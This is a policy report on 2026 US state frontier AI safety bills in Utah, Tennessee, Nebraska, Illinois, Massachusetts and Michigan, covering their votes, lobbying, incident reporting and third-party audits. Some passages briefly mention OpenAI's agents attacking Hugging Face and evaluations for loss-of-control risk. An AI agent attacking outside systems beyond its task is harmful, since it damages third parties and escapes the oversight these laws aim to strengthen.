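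If he was right, the bill would have placed no duties on a laboratory that trained the world's most powerful model but offered no chatbot to the public. In that case it was a child-safety bill, and Tennessee had given up on a frontier law before either chamber was ready to vote.

The Tennessee Senate took up SB 2171 on Wednesday, 15 April, and sent it to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The next day the House adopted an amendment by Zachary, 92 to 1, and passed HB 1898, 94 to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). HB 1898 had at least one Democratic cosponsor, Jason Powell, according to Legilist. The Senate committee did not send its bill back, and the legislation died when the legislature's two-year session ended. To revive it, a sponsor will have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

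It is not publicly known who asked for the return to committee. BillTrack50 lists it as the Senate version's last action and gives no reason. Lack of time is not a sufficient explanation, because the Senate kept passing bills for at least another week. On 23 April it approved a different AI bill, also cosponsored by Yager, by 27 votes to 0, according to PRIA's *SB 1493* (2026). Senators therefore had eight days to revive SB 2171, seven of them after a unanimous House vote.

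The White House may have wanted more than the cuts it got, or the industry groups may have persuaded senators on a business committee. Yager may also have agreed to the delay himself, perhaps because the two chambers' texts differed. The choice of committee fits the industry explanation slightly better, but a bill that regulates companies would normally go to a commerce committee anyway. Sending a bill back so late often kills it, because committees tend to finish their work before the full chamber does.

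### Nebraska's LB 1083

Senators Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn introduced Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) on 15 January, and the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee heard it on 9 February. Nobody testified against it. The committee's statement lists eight supporters, including Doris, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and a representative of the state attorney general.

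Bebe Strnad of the attorney general's office said that the bill left all technical decisions to developers and experts but would give the state tools to act when companies fell short of their own standards, according to the Nebraska Legislature's report of the hearing. Her office, which endorsed the bill, would have received the incident reports and enforced the law.

On 19 February Storer made LB 1083 a priority bill. Each Nebraska senator can choose only one priority bill, which usually gets a better chance of debate. The committee approved the bill 7 to 0, with one member absent. On 24 March it went to General File, the first round of floor debate, with a committee amendment attached. According to Axios, an amendment limited the bill to chatbots. The committee amendment is the only one from that period listed in LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026), so it probably made the change. White House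 officials had also spoken to Nebraska legislators about the bill, but Storer did not comment publicly, and no one has linked a particular edit to a particular call.

LegiScan records no floor vote on the bill. On 17 April the legislature postponed the bill indefinitely, as it does with bills still unfinished when a session ends.

Three days earlier, Governor Jim Pillen had approved a different chatbot law. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) combines rules on agricultural data with a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Senator Mike Jacobson, who chaired the committee that handled LB 1083, introduced LB 525 at the governor's request. It passed 49 to 0, according to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Legislature Bill 525* (2026), which dates the signature to 17 April, though the act itself gives 14 April.

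The new law does not seem to include any of LB 1083. Its chatbot part has the same name as LB 1185, a separate bill by Senator Eliot Bostar that the committee heard alongside Storer's. According to Ungovr's *Nebraska* (2026), operators must, from 1 July 2027, tell users that they are talking to an AI, and their chatbots may not claim to be human or to provide professional mental-health care. The law also requires safeguards for minors, whereas LB 1083 would have left companies to choose their own.

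Nebraska will now require the companion app from the earlier example, which has three million users and runs on a licensed model, to identify itself as an AI. Ungovr's summary of LB 525 lists no duty for the company to publish a child protection plan or report incidents, both of which LB 1083 would have required. Under that summary, LB 525 places no duties on a frontier developer that has no conversational service.

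LB 525 may have made Storer's bill, LB 1083, easier to abandon. After the amendment removed its frontier duties, LB 1083 was a second chatbot bill competing for time with one that had the governor's support. This is an inference from the sequence of events, but it would explain why the bill failed even if the White House did not block a final vote.

Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* lists a resolution from Storer, LR 421, for a study between sessions of how state and federal laws address AI risks to public safety and what Nebraska should do about them. The study could lead to a revival of the frontier AI half of the bill, but it does not commit the legislature to anything.

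### The case against the bills, and the replies

The White House has publicly argued that AI companies need one set of rules. Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told reporters in March that developers need certainty that only Congress can provide, and that the first step is a national framework that avoids a "patchwork". On this view, even a good state law is a problem, because companies must also follow the laws of other states.

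Republican sponsors doubted that a federal standard was coming, though they did not dispute that one would be better. Fiefia told NPR that Congress was in gridlock and could not act even if it wanted to. Senator Tracy Pennycuick of Pennsylvania said that waiting for Washington "just takes too long". Senator Angela Paxton of Texas said avoiding a patchwork of state laws was a good rule of thumb, but she wanted states to keep their power to legislate until strong federal rules existed.

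The Tennessee bill would have lapsed once Congress enacted a federal AI framework. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objected that this was not enough, because federal legislation "may take years to materialize" and companies would face compliance burdens and legal uncertainty in the meantime. This objection unintentionally supports the sponsors' case for acting now, because if Congress does take years, any federal protection will be delayed as well.

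CCIA's argument about burden is stronger. It said that even a temporary law could discourage companies from investing in AI or offering it in Tennessee. A large developer that already publishes a framework in California would have little extra to write, but it would have to report to another regulator, face another set of potential fines, and have its statements read by another attorney general. CCIA (2026) had also opposed LB 1083 in a letter to Storer dated 18 March, five weeks after the hearing where no opponent appeared.

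McCay put the economic objection more strongly, saying HB 286 "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which would have fined only large frontier developers, not Utah's own startups. A company such as OpenAI could not have escaped the law by staying in California while serving users in Utah. A large developer could have withheld a product from the state, but the bill mostly required documents that such a company already had to produce elsewhere.

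The Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, a taxpayers' group, urged Tennessee representatives to vote no because the bill would fine companies for failing to publish "an approved safety plan" (CCAGW, 2026). The word "approved" is misleading because companies would have written their own plans, and the bill as Legilist summarized it in January had no step for officials to approve them.

The argument that AI safety is a national matter came up most often in Utah, but nobody explained it in detail. One version would be that a state has no expertise in biological weapons or foreign spies, and that published safety plans could help an adversary. HB 286 addressed part of this by letting companies redact anything that threatened national security and letting the state office consider the same risk before passing on their reports. The office could also accept equivalent or stricter federal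 reporting rules.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies doubted that security was the real motive, noting that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but Sacks could be right about the bill even if he is wrong about the chips.

Some opponents in Utah thought parents should be responsible for children's use of AI. Chris Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a Utah group that promotes new technology, objected to treating AI differently from television or streaming, which regulators leave to families. A survey by the Sutherland Institute, another Utah think tank, partly supported this view. In it, 80% of voters said monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, and 3% said it was the state's. But 87% of the same voters wanted some or heavy regulation of AI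 businesses. These answers are compatible, since a parent can supervise a child and still want the company to disclose what it knows.

Parents who had lost children, members of the advocacy group ParentsRISE!, wrote to Cox and the legislative leaders in support of HB 286. They called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered no specific objection, legal argument or amendment.

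Many Republicans shared the complaint about process. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They argued that state action was consistent with conservative principles. Fiefia later told activists that defending states' rights was especially important when one's own party held the presidency.

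Conservative commentators also objected. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its promise to spare child-safety laws. The executive order's exemption was narrower than the piece suggested, but the political complaint is easier to understand because the first state bill to draw a written rebuke came from a Republican in Utah, not from California.

The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended HB 286 as a measured bill that created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no private right of action. Members of the public could not sue under the bill, but an employee who suffered retaliation could.

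### Did the White House stop the bills?

| | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Nebraska LB 1083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest vote for the whole bill | 8 to 0 in a House committee | 94 to 0 in the House | 7 to 0 in committee |
| White House involvement | Talks with the sponsor, then a memo opposing any version | Review of the text and a phone call to suggest cuts | Talks with legislators, reported by unnamed sources |
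| Effect on the text | None known | Narrowed, perhaps to chatbots alone | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Last step before it failed | House returned it to the Rules Committee, 3 March | Senate returned it to Commerce and Labor, 15 April | Legislature postponed it indefinitely, 17 April |

No committee or chamber voted down any of the three bills. Leaders and committees let them lapse, so hardly any legislator had to oppose them on the record or explain why. The only recorded "no" in the final Tennessee House votes was against an amendment. The lack of recorded opposition is the main reason it is hard to establish why the bills failed. It would also be expected if members liked the bills but did not want a conflict with the White House.

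There is good evidence that the White House influenced the text of the Tennessee bill, because the sponsor described that influence, and fairly good evidence that it influenced the outcome in Utah. The evidence that it influenced the outcome in Tennessee is weaker, because sponsors accepted the suggested cuts and something in the Senate still stopped the bill. The White House is not known to have endorsed the amended version. It may have regarded the cuts as a condition for staying silent, in which case the sponsors gave up most of the bill without gaining its support.

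Timing may partly explain the difference between the two approaches. When the White House wrote to Utah in February, it had not yet told Congress which state laws it would leave alone. Its recommendations of 20 March left room for state child protection laws, which gave officials something to offer Yager in April. Fiefia had in effect tried the same division by putting companion chatbots in HB 438, which the Senate also rejected.

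Bills also fail for ordinary reasons. By MultiState's count, only about 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025 became law. The Illinois version of the combined bill also failed, and Democratic leaders there had little reason to defer to Trump. Three failures out of three would be unremarkable for typical bills. The ordinary failure rate explains less here, though, because typical bills don't pass a chamber 94 to 0 or win every committee vote.

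Events in other states make the White House explanation more plausible. The AP reported in April that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri had stalled because of the administration's resistance. In Florida, the House speaker said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws and refused to bring up an AI bill that the state Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported. These bills covered other subjects, but in each case a Republican legislature held back a measure that some of its members wanted.

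## How did Illinois pass a frontier AI law, and what does it require?

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, sixteen days after its text first appeared. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, the House approved it 110 to 0 on 27 May, and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Similar bills died that spring in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. Most of the act repeats the California and New York laws, but it adds a yearly outside audit, which neither of those states requires. The auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate.

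### The competing bills

In early 2026 the Illinois Senate had three rival frontier AI bills, all introduced by Democrats. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced both SB 3261, the combined bill, and SB 3312, the near-copy of California's SB 53. Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced SB 3444, which would have shielded developers that published safety documents from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless the developers had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A subcommittee on AI, chaired by Cunningham, heard all three bills on 9 April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI.

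OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited liability. Until then it had mostly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable, according to a Wired report that Miller (2026) quotes in *It's just a bill*.

Law professors criticized SB 3444's liability shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. A company that blasts rock with dynamite, for instance, normally pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. SB 3444 would have excused an AI developer that took too few precautions. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very weak requirements.

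Anthropic opposed the bill too. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and said Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead.

By mid-May OpenAI had backed away from the liability shield in SB 3444. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield, in written testimony that Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published in part. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that it had stayed silent on the shield, which some people took as an endorsement.

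This explanation is hard to accept. The shield was the main point of SB 3444, and the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) begins with it. An OpenAI spokesperson had also told Wired in April that the company supported the bill's approach. But besides disowning the shield, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, apparently the first time it had supported third-party audits in a state bill.

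### Sixteen days in May

Illinois lawmakers put new text into an existing placeholder bill, SB 315. Senator Don Harmon, the Senate president, had filed it in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". Legislative leaders in Illinois file many placeholders so that they have a bill ready when members agree on something late in a session. SB 315 cleared a committee in March 2025 and then sat unused for more than a year, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

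On 11 May 2026 Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced everything after the enacting clause with the AI act. The Senate's Executive Committee approved the amendment 13 to 0 two days later. Edly-Allen filed three more between 19 and 21 May, and on 21 May the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill. The House Executive Committee approved it 12 to 0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it unchanged the next day. Representative Daniel Didech, its main House sponsor, then filed a motion to reconsider the vote, which held the bill in the House until Didech withdrew the motion on 29 May.

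The new text combined parts of the earlier bills with New York's law:

- The yearly audit came from SB 3261.
- The choice of the state's emergency management agency to receive reports matches SB 3312.
- The 72-hour deadline, the register of developers and the scale of fines match New York's RAISE Act.
- Nothing remains of the shield in SB 3444. Section 30 of the act instead preserves every right and remedy that people already have under other laws, so a person harmed by a frontier model can still sue.

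SB 315 also dropped the child-protection half of SB 3261 while keeping frontier duties. The Senate addressed some of that subject in a separate bill requiring AI companies to detect signs that a user may be suicidal and refer the person to a crisis service. In Utah and Tennessee, by contrast, sponsors had kept or tried to keep the chatbot rules while the frontier duties came under attack.

Republicans helped pass the bill. Its chief co-sponsors included the Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran in the Senate and Tony McCombie in the House. Cunningham also signed on, although SB 315 had displaced Cunningham's own bill. Curran had criticized the bill at first, complaining in committee that nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbor from acting as the auditor. The sponsors then added rules on who may audit, what the audit must include and how to protect confidential information.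 CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the amendments drew on requests from the emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments also moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028.

When Governor Pritzker signed the act, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. He said they had been unwilling because many of them were captive to special interests that profit from the lack of rules.

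### Who supported it, and who objected

OpenAI said it supported SB 315 because Congress was deadlocked. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Politico that the company wanted several large states to pass matching laws that would together work as a national standard. The company calls this "reverse federalism". Illinois was its next target after California and New York.

In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) had already written to California to recommend avoiding state rules that duplicated or conflicted with those of other democracies, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models. In 2026 it still wanted one set of rules, but now accepted that states would write them and that they could include audits. Transformer suggests that OpenAI may have come to take the risks more seriously, or may have noticed that public opinion had shifted. The outcry over SB 3444, a month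 before the change, makes the second explanation at least as likely.

Anthropic argued that the bill made practices "leading labs already follow voluntarily" into a baseline for every leading developer, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Like Anthropic's 2025 template, this baseline also suits a company that already meets it.

Some industry groups opposed the bill, including the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI, which the firm also funds, announced its support only after the bill had passed, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned in April that Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" that companies might leave. In May it still objected to requiring private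 auditors to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certification.

The fullest objection is NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). Amy Bos, who also wrote the group's letter against the Tennessee bill, sent it to the House committee on 26 May. She argued that no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for auditing the safety of frontier models, so the law requires impossible audits and fines companies for not completing them.

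In testimony, Bos criticized a ban on models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk. Both appeared in SB 3261, but neither is in the text that the House committee was considering. Bos also objected that SB 315 does not define "meaningful human oversight," but the same phrase is in the California law, which has been in force since January 2026.

Bos also warned that startups would suffer most and that frontier development would move to friendlier states. But the audit duty starts only above $500 million in annual revenue, and the act applies to any company that deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. A developer that moved its office to Texas would therefore have the same duties unless it also stopped serving Illinois.

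### What the act requires

The enrolled text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as the California and New York laws.

The duties start in two stages.

| Start date | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of internal-use risks; run an anonymous reporting channel | Publish a short transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; respect the whistleblower rules |
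| 1 January 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year | Nothing further |

The act's January 1, 2028 date applies only to the framework and the audit, but some summaries are unclear about this. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists transparency reports and incident reports after the words "beginning January 1, 2028".

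The safety framework covers the same ten topics as California's. Developers must describe how they "approach" each topic, which is California's wording and is less strict than New York's. A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Illinois requires reports on new models to have the same contents as California does, but large developers must also publish the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then use software to compare several companies' reports.

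Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a death resulting from stolen model weights, to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report is due within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The separate 24-hour alert for imminent danger is the same as in California and New York.

The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) correctly gives 72 hours. Summaries that give 15 days describe SB 3261 as introduced, as Cutinello's account of the April hearing shows.

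The act sets a shorter deadline than SB 3261 but defines an incident more narrowly. It uses California's four categories, so it would be as unclear in Illinois as in California whether an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face counts as an incident.

Members of the public can also file reports. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and starting in 2029 the agency will publish an anonymized summary each year.

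Illinois's register works like New York's, with the same cost-sharing and $1,000 daily fine, but large developers must renew their disclosure statements every year instead of every two. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more, so most listed companies would not have to name anyone.

The law's whistleblower protections for safety staff and its anonymous internal reporting channel follow California's. Safety staff may also report through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

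Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new law. This protection is broader than the one in Connecticut's SB 5. In Illinois, a salesperson who warns a manager that the company has ignored its own safety framework would be protected, even though the new law's own whistleblower section covers only safety staff.

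The public-records exemption contains a drafting error. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 deals with something else. A court would probably correct the error, but until one does, a safety researcher who reports to the state cannot be completely certain that the report will stay out of public files.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. They cover missing or false documents, unreported incidents, missing audits and failure to follow the company's own framework. As in California and New York, the fines apply only to large developers. The act creates no private right to sue over a breach and bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models themselves.

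The state must designate any federal rules that developers can follow instead of the Illinois ones. Illinois adds a condition, highlighted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the federal rules must require third-party audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law that only required companies to publish frameworks and report incidents would not qualify.

### How the audit works

A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

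**Who may audit.** The act has no license, exam or register for auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired a few safety researchers would qualify, as would a research group that had learned how to run an audit. No state official approves the choice of auditor, and the act sets no penalty for a careless one.

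Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. The act doesn't define a financial interest. A strict reading might disqualify an accounting firm whose pension fund holds shares in a listed AI company it audits, while a loose one might allow an auditor that hopes to sell the developer other services. The act also doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years.

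The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and maintain confidentiality, and it may restrict note-taking and copying.

The audit covers section 10 of the act, which contains the framework and the duty to follow it, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risks, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the 72-hour reporting rule, the register or the whistleblower rules. The auditor would examine how a developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe that, but would not have to check whether the developer met the state's reporting deadline.

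The auditor's report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, it must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have real authority. The report lists the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, describes the methods, and is signed by the lead auditor.

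Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to publish it in redacted form, together with a summary, and to send the redacted version to the agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. SB 3261, by contrast, did not require publication.

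When the attorney general asks for the report, the act entitles the office only to a version "with redactions", so an official deciding whether to sue may have little more information than the public. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, and the public-records exemption implies that the state may at some point hold a full copy.

If an audit finds a problem, the act sets no deadline for fixing it, does not stop the company from releasing models, and does not require the auditor to alert the state. But under other parts of the act, the developer has to publish the finding, and failing to follow its own framework is a violation, so the report may be the attorney general's best evidence. A developer that publicly claimed full compliance after such a report would also risk a fine for a misleading statement.

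### One company's first audit year

Suppose the startup from the earlier example, which has a frontier model and $200 million in revenue, grows to $600 million in revenue for 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and immediately needs a disclosure statement and a published framework. The 90-day grace period applies only to the audit and ends on 31 March.

In the framework, the company promises that an outside biology team will test every new model before release and that no more than 40 named employees will have access to the model weights. The company also says it will weigh the test results "carefully" before deciding whether to deploy.

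In April the startup hires an audit firm. One of the startup's large investors also owns part of that firm. As worded, the independence rule does not forbid this, because the investor is neither the developer nor the auditor.

In June the company releases a new model with a transparency report. In September the auditors spend three weeks in its offices. They find that 55 people had access to the weights, and that the biology team finished its tests four days after the release. They can't fault the company on its promise to weigh results carefully, because nobody can show that it broke that promise.

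The report arrives on 1 October. It describes the late tests and the access list as material deviations, attributes them to a rushed launch, and recommends requiring the biology team's written approval before release. By 31 October the company must publish a summary and the report, redacting how it stores the weights.

The attorney general could now sue for up to $1 million, about 0.17% of the year's revenue. The company can avoid the same finding in 2029 by following the recommendation or by rewriting the framework to allow 60 people access and permit testing after release. If it rewrites the framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days, which would be awkward so soon after the audit.

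Without an audit, hardly anyone outside the company would have known about the late tests. A reader of the framework and transparency report would have assumed the company had kept its promise.

### Will there be qualified auditors by 2028?

NetChoice is right that there are no agreed standards for auditing frontier AI safety. OpenAI implicitly conceded this when it called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop some. But the conclusion that compliance is impossible holds only if the act requires proof that a model is safe.

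The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and compare what a company wrote with what it did. Counting the people with access to a file, or checking whether a test came before a release, is familiar work for auditors. They need technical expertise to understand the tests, but they do not have to certify that the model is harmless. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the duty with the third-party audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

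The delay to 2028 also helps, giving the field about a year and a half from the bill's passage to build expertise, according to MultiState. Few companies both train models of this size and earn more than $500 million, so the first year will probably require a few dozen audits at most. The act requires these companies to hire an auditor each year and to publish within 30 days of receiving the report, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

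Bos proposed that Illinois first commission a study of whether auditors exist and require audits only once they do. But few firms will train staff for an audit that no one has to buy, and a fixed date gives them a reason to. The act has no exception for the case where no competent auditor is available in 2028, so a developer would then have to rely on the attorney general's restraint. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure, not the $3 million that Bos cited.

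I expect the shortage to affect the quality of auditors more than their number. The competence test is loose enough for many firms to pass, and a developer choosing among them may prefer an undemanding one. The requirement to publish the auditor's methods and signature offers some protection, because a firm that approves everything will have its name on the result. Accreditation would offer more, and Transformer reports that advocates discussed it as one of the next steps after the bill passed.

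The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement could also leave the Illinois act more exposed to federal challenge than the California and New York laws. That seems plausible for a compelled speech claim, because the act makes a company publish an outsider's criticism of it, which is less purely factual than a release date. The requirement adds less to an interstate commerce claim, because although an audit costs money, it does not conflict with any other state's rules, and one report can serve a developer everywhere.

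### Can an audit catch a weak plan?

The audit mostly can't establish whether a company's policies are any good. The law firm Akerman calls the act "intentionally modest" because companies disclose their policies, auditors verify that they follow them, and the public judges the policies' quality. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise describes the audit as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

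The audit could make plans weaker, because a cautious lawyer would advise developers to make vague promises that are easy to keep. A developer that promises that outside experts will test every model, and names the result that would stop a release, could receive a bad report and a fine for breaking its promise once. One that promises only to "consider expert input where appropriate" would pass every year.

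SB 3261 addressed this by having the auditor check for vague wording and by requiring that a plan be good enough to prevent an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The enrolled act omits both. Losing the check for vague wording matters more for the audit, and restoring it would burden developers very little, since the auditor would only have to point out the sentences that commit the company to nothing.

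Several parts of the act make vague plans less of a problem. A plan that skips one of the ten topics fails the audit. The auditor must assess internal controls whether or not anything went wrong, so the public will see an outsider's view of whether safety staff have any power, even at a company with a vague plan. The act also bans misleading statements, so a company takes a legal risk if it advertises rigorous testing when its plan promises none. New York's law, which takes effect a year before the Illinois audits begin, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and a company is unlikely to write a vaguer framework for Illinois alone.

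Still, few people can tell a strict threshold from a lax one, so in practice researchers, journalists, rival companies and the staff of other legislatures will judge the plans. They can already compare companies' published plans. The audits will also let them compare each plan with what the company did, which until now only employees could do.

Advocates also want outside bodies to test the models themselves, which Massachusetts is considering. Illinois's emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the state's act in its first yearly report, due by 1 January 2029. By then, it will have seen at most one round of audits.

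## What are Massachusetts and Michigan still deciding?

Massachusetts legislators have until 5 January 2027 to decide whether the largest AI developers must hire outside experts to evaluate their models for catastrophic risk. No state requires this yet. The Senate approved this requirement in July 2026 as Section 164 of an economic development bill, but the House version contains nothing on frontier AI, and six negotiators are still working on a compromise. Michigan's bill, HB 4668, is much less likely to pass. A House committee approved it in September 2025, but trackers show no vote by the full House, and the legislature's two-year session ends in December.

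### How the Massachusetts proposal grew

In January 2025, Senator Barry Finegold filed the first version of the Massachusetts bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). The legislature's technology committee replaced it with *Senate No. 2630* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), which closely copies California's SB 53. The new text was filed on 8 October 2025, nine days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

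The proposal next appeared inside a much larger bill. Governor Maura Healey had proposed an economic development package without any AI safeguards, as Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported. The House passed its version by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July 2026, also without them. (The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026) lists that vote under the number H 5562, while Senate documents call the House bill H 5576.)

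On 16 July the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means, proposed replacing the House text with its own text, which included a chapter on frontier AI and was printed as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* (2026). A week later Senator Rush offered an amendment, printed as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that went well beyond California's law. It added regular risk reports, a yearly third-party audit and an independent evaluation of the models. Its audit wording is nearly the same as that of the Illinois act, which Governor Pritzker had signed 17 days earlier.

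The Senate passed the package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The AI chapter, with Rush's additions, became Section 164 of the final Senate text, S 3228.

### What Section 164 requires

Section 164, as the Massachusetts Legislature printed it, would cover the same companies as SB 53 because it uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same, but starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of more than 50. The safety framework would have to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, which is New York's stricter wording. Section 164 also adds an eleventh topic, the ability of a developer's models to automate AI research.

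Section 164 would make developers report more incidents than California, New York or Illinois do, because it uses the combined bills' wider definition of an incident. Under that definition, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have 15 days to report to the attorney general, the same deadline as in California. A separate chapter of the section would make businesses tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

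Large frontier developers would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would have to assess the catastrophic risk from every frontier model the company has released, and from any model it uses only internally that is materially more capable than those. It would also have to include enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's assessments, so companies would find it much harder to be vague in these reports.

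The independent evaluation is the most unusual duty. It covers a large frontier developer's frontier models, and the evaluator must have access to the most capable of them, including unreleased ones. The evaluation must address each type of catastrophic risk: help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control. The evaluator must also assess how far the models can automate AI research and whether that makes the other risks worse or harder to monitor. The evaluator also reviews the company's latest risk report and states any disagreement with it.

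A company could hire one evaluator or split the work among several, for example by having one test for biological weapons risks and another for cyberattack risks. Evaluators may not depend on the company financially or in any other way, but the company may pay them at market rates unless the state arranges other funding. Before accepting the work, they must certify their independence to the attorney general and disclose their funding and any other recent work for the company. In the Illinois example, an investor legally owned part of both the startup and its auditor. In Massachusetts, the auditor would probably have to disclose that investor.

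A company would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and complete an evaluation at least every 120 days, regardless of when it releases new models. If an evaluation ends on 1 March and the company releases a much stronger model on 5 March, the next evaluation could come as late as 29 June, and the public might not see the result for another month. Section 164 would therefore let outsiders check a dangerous model after its release, but it would not require the company to wait for their evaluation before releasing it.

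| | Yearly audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and publish what the law requires? | How dangerous are the models, and is the company's risk report right? |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Unredacted documents and other necessary material | The same, plus the most capable models and reasonable answers to questions |
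| Who publishes the report | The company, within 30 days of receiving it | The evaluator, within 30 days of delivering it to the company |

The start dates conflict. One clause brings the whole frontier chapter into force on 1 July 2027, while two others start the audits and evaluations on 1 January 2027, four days before the session ends. Another clause requires a company to publish changes to its framework "not less than 30 days" after making them, though the drafters presumably meant "not more than". The negotiators can correct both errors.

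### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose the startup from the earlier examples, now a large frontier developer, promises in its framework to keep unreleased model weights on machines that two people must unlock together. A team in a hurry copies the weights to an ordinary server, where a foreign spy could steal them. An auditor comparing the promise with the access records would find the breach. Evaluators who spent a month questioning the model would probably miss it, because the model gives the same answers wherever its weights are stored. (Section 164 tells evaluators to take safeguards into account, so a careful one might ask.)

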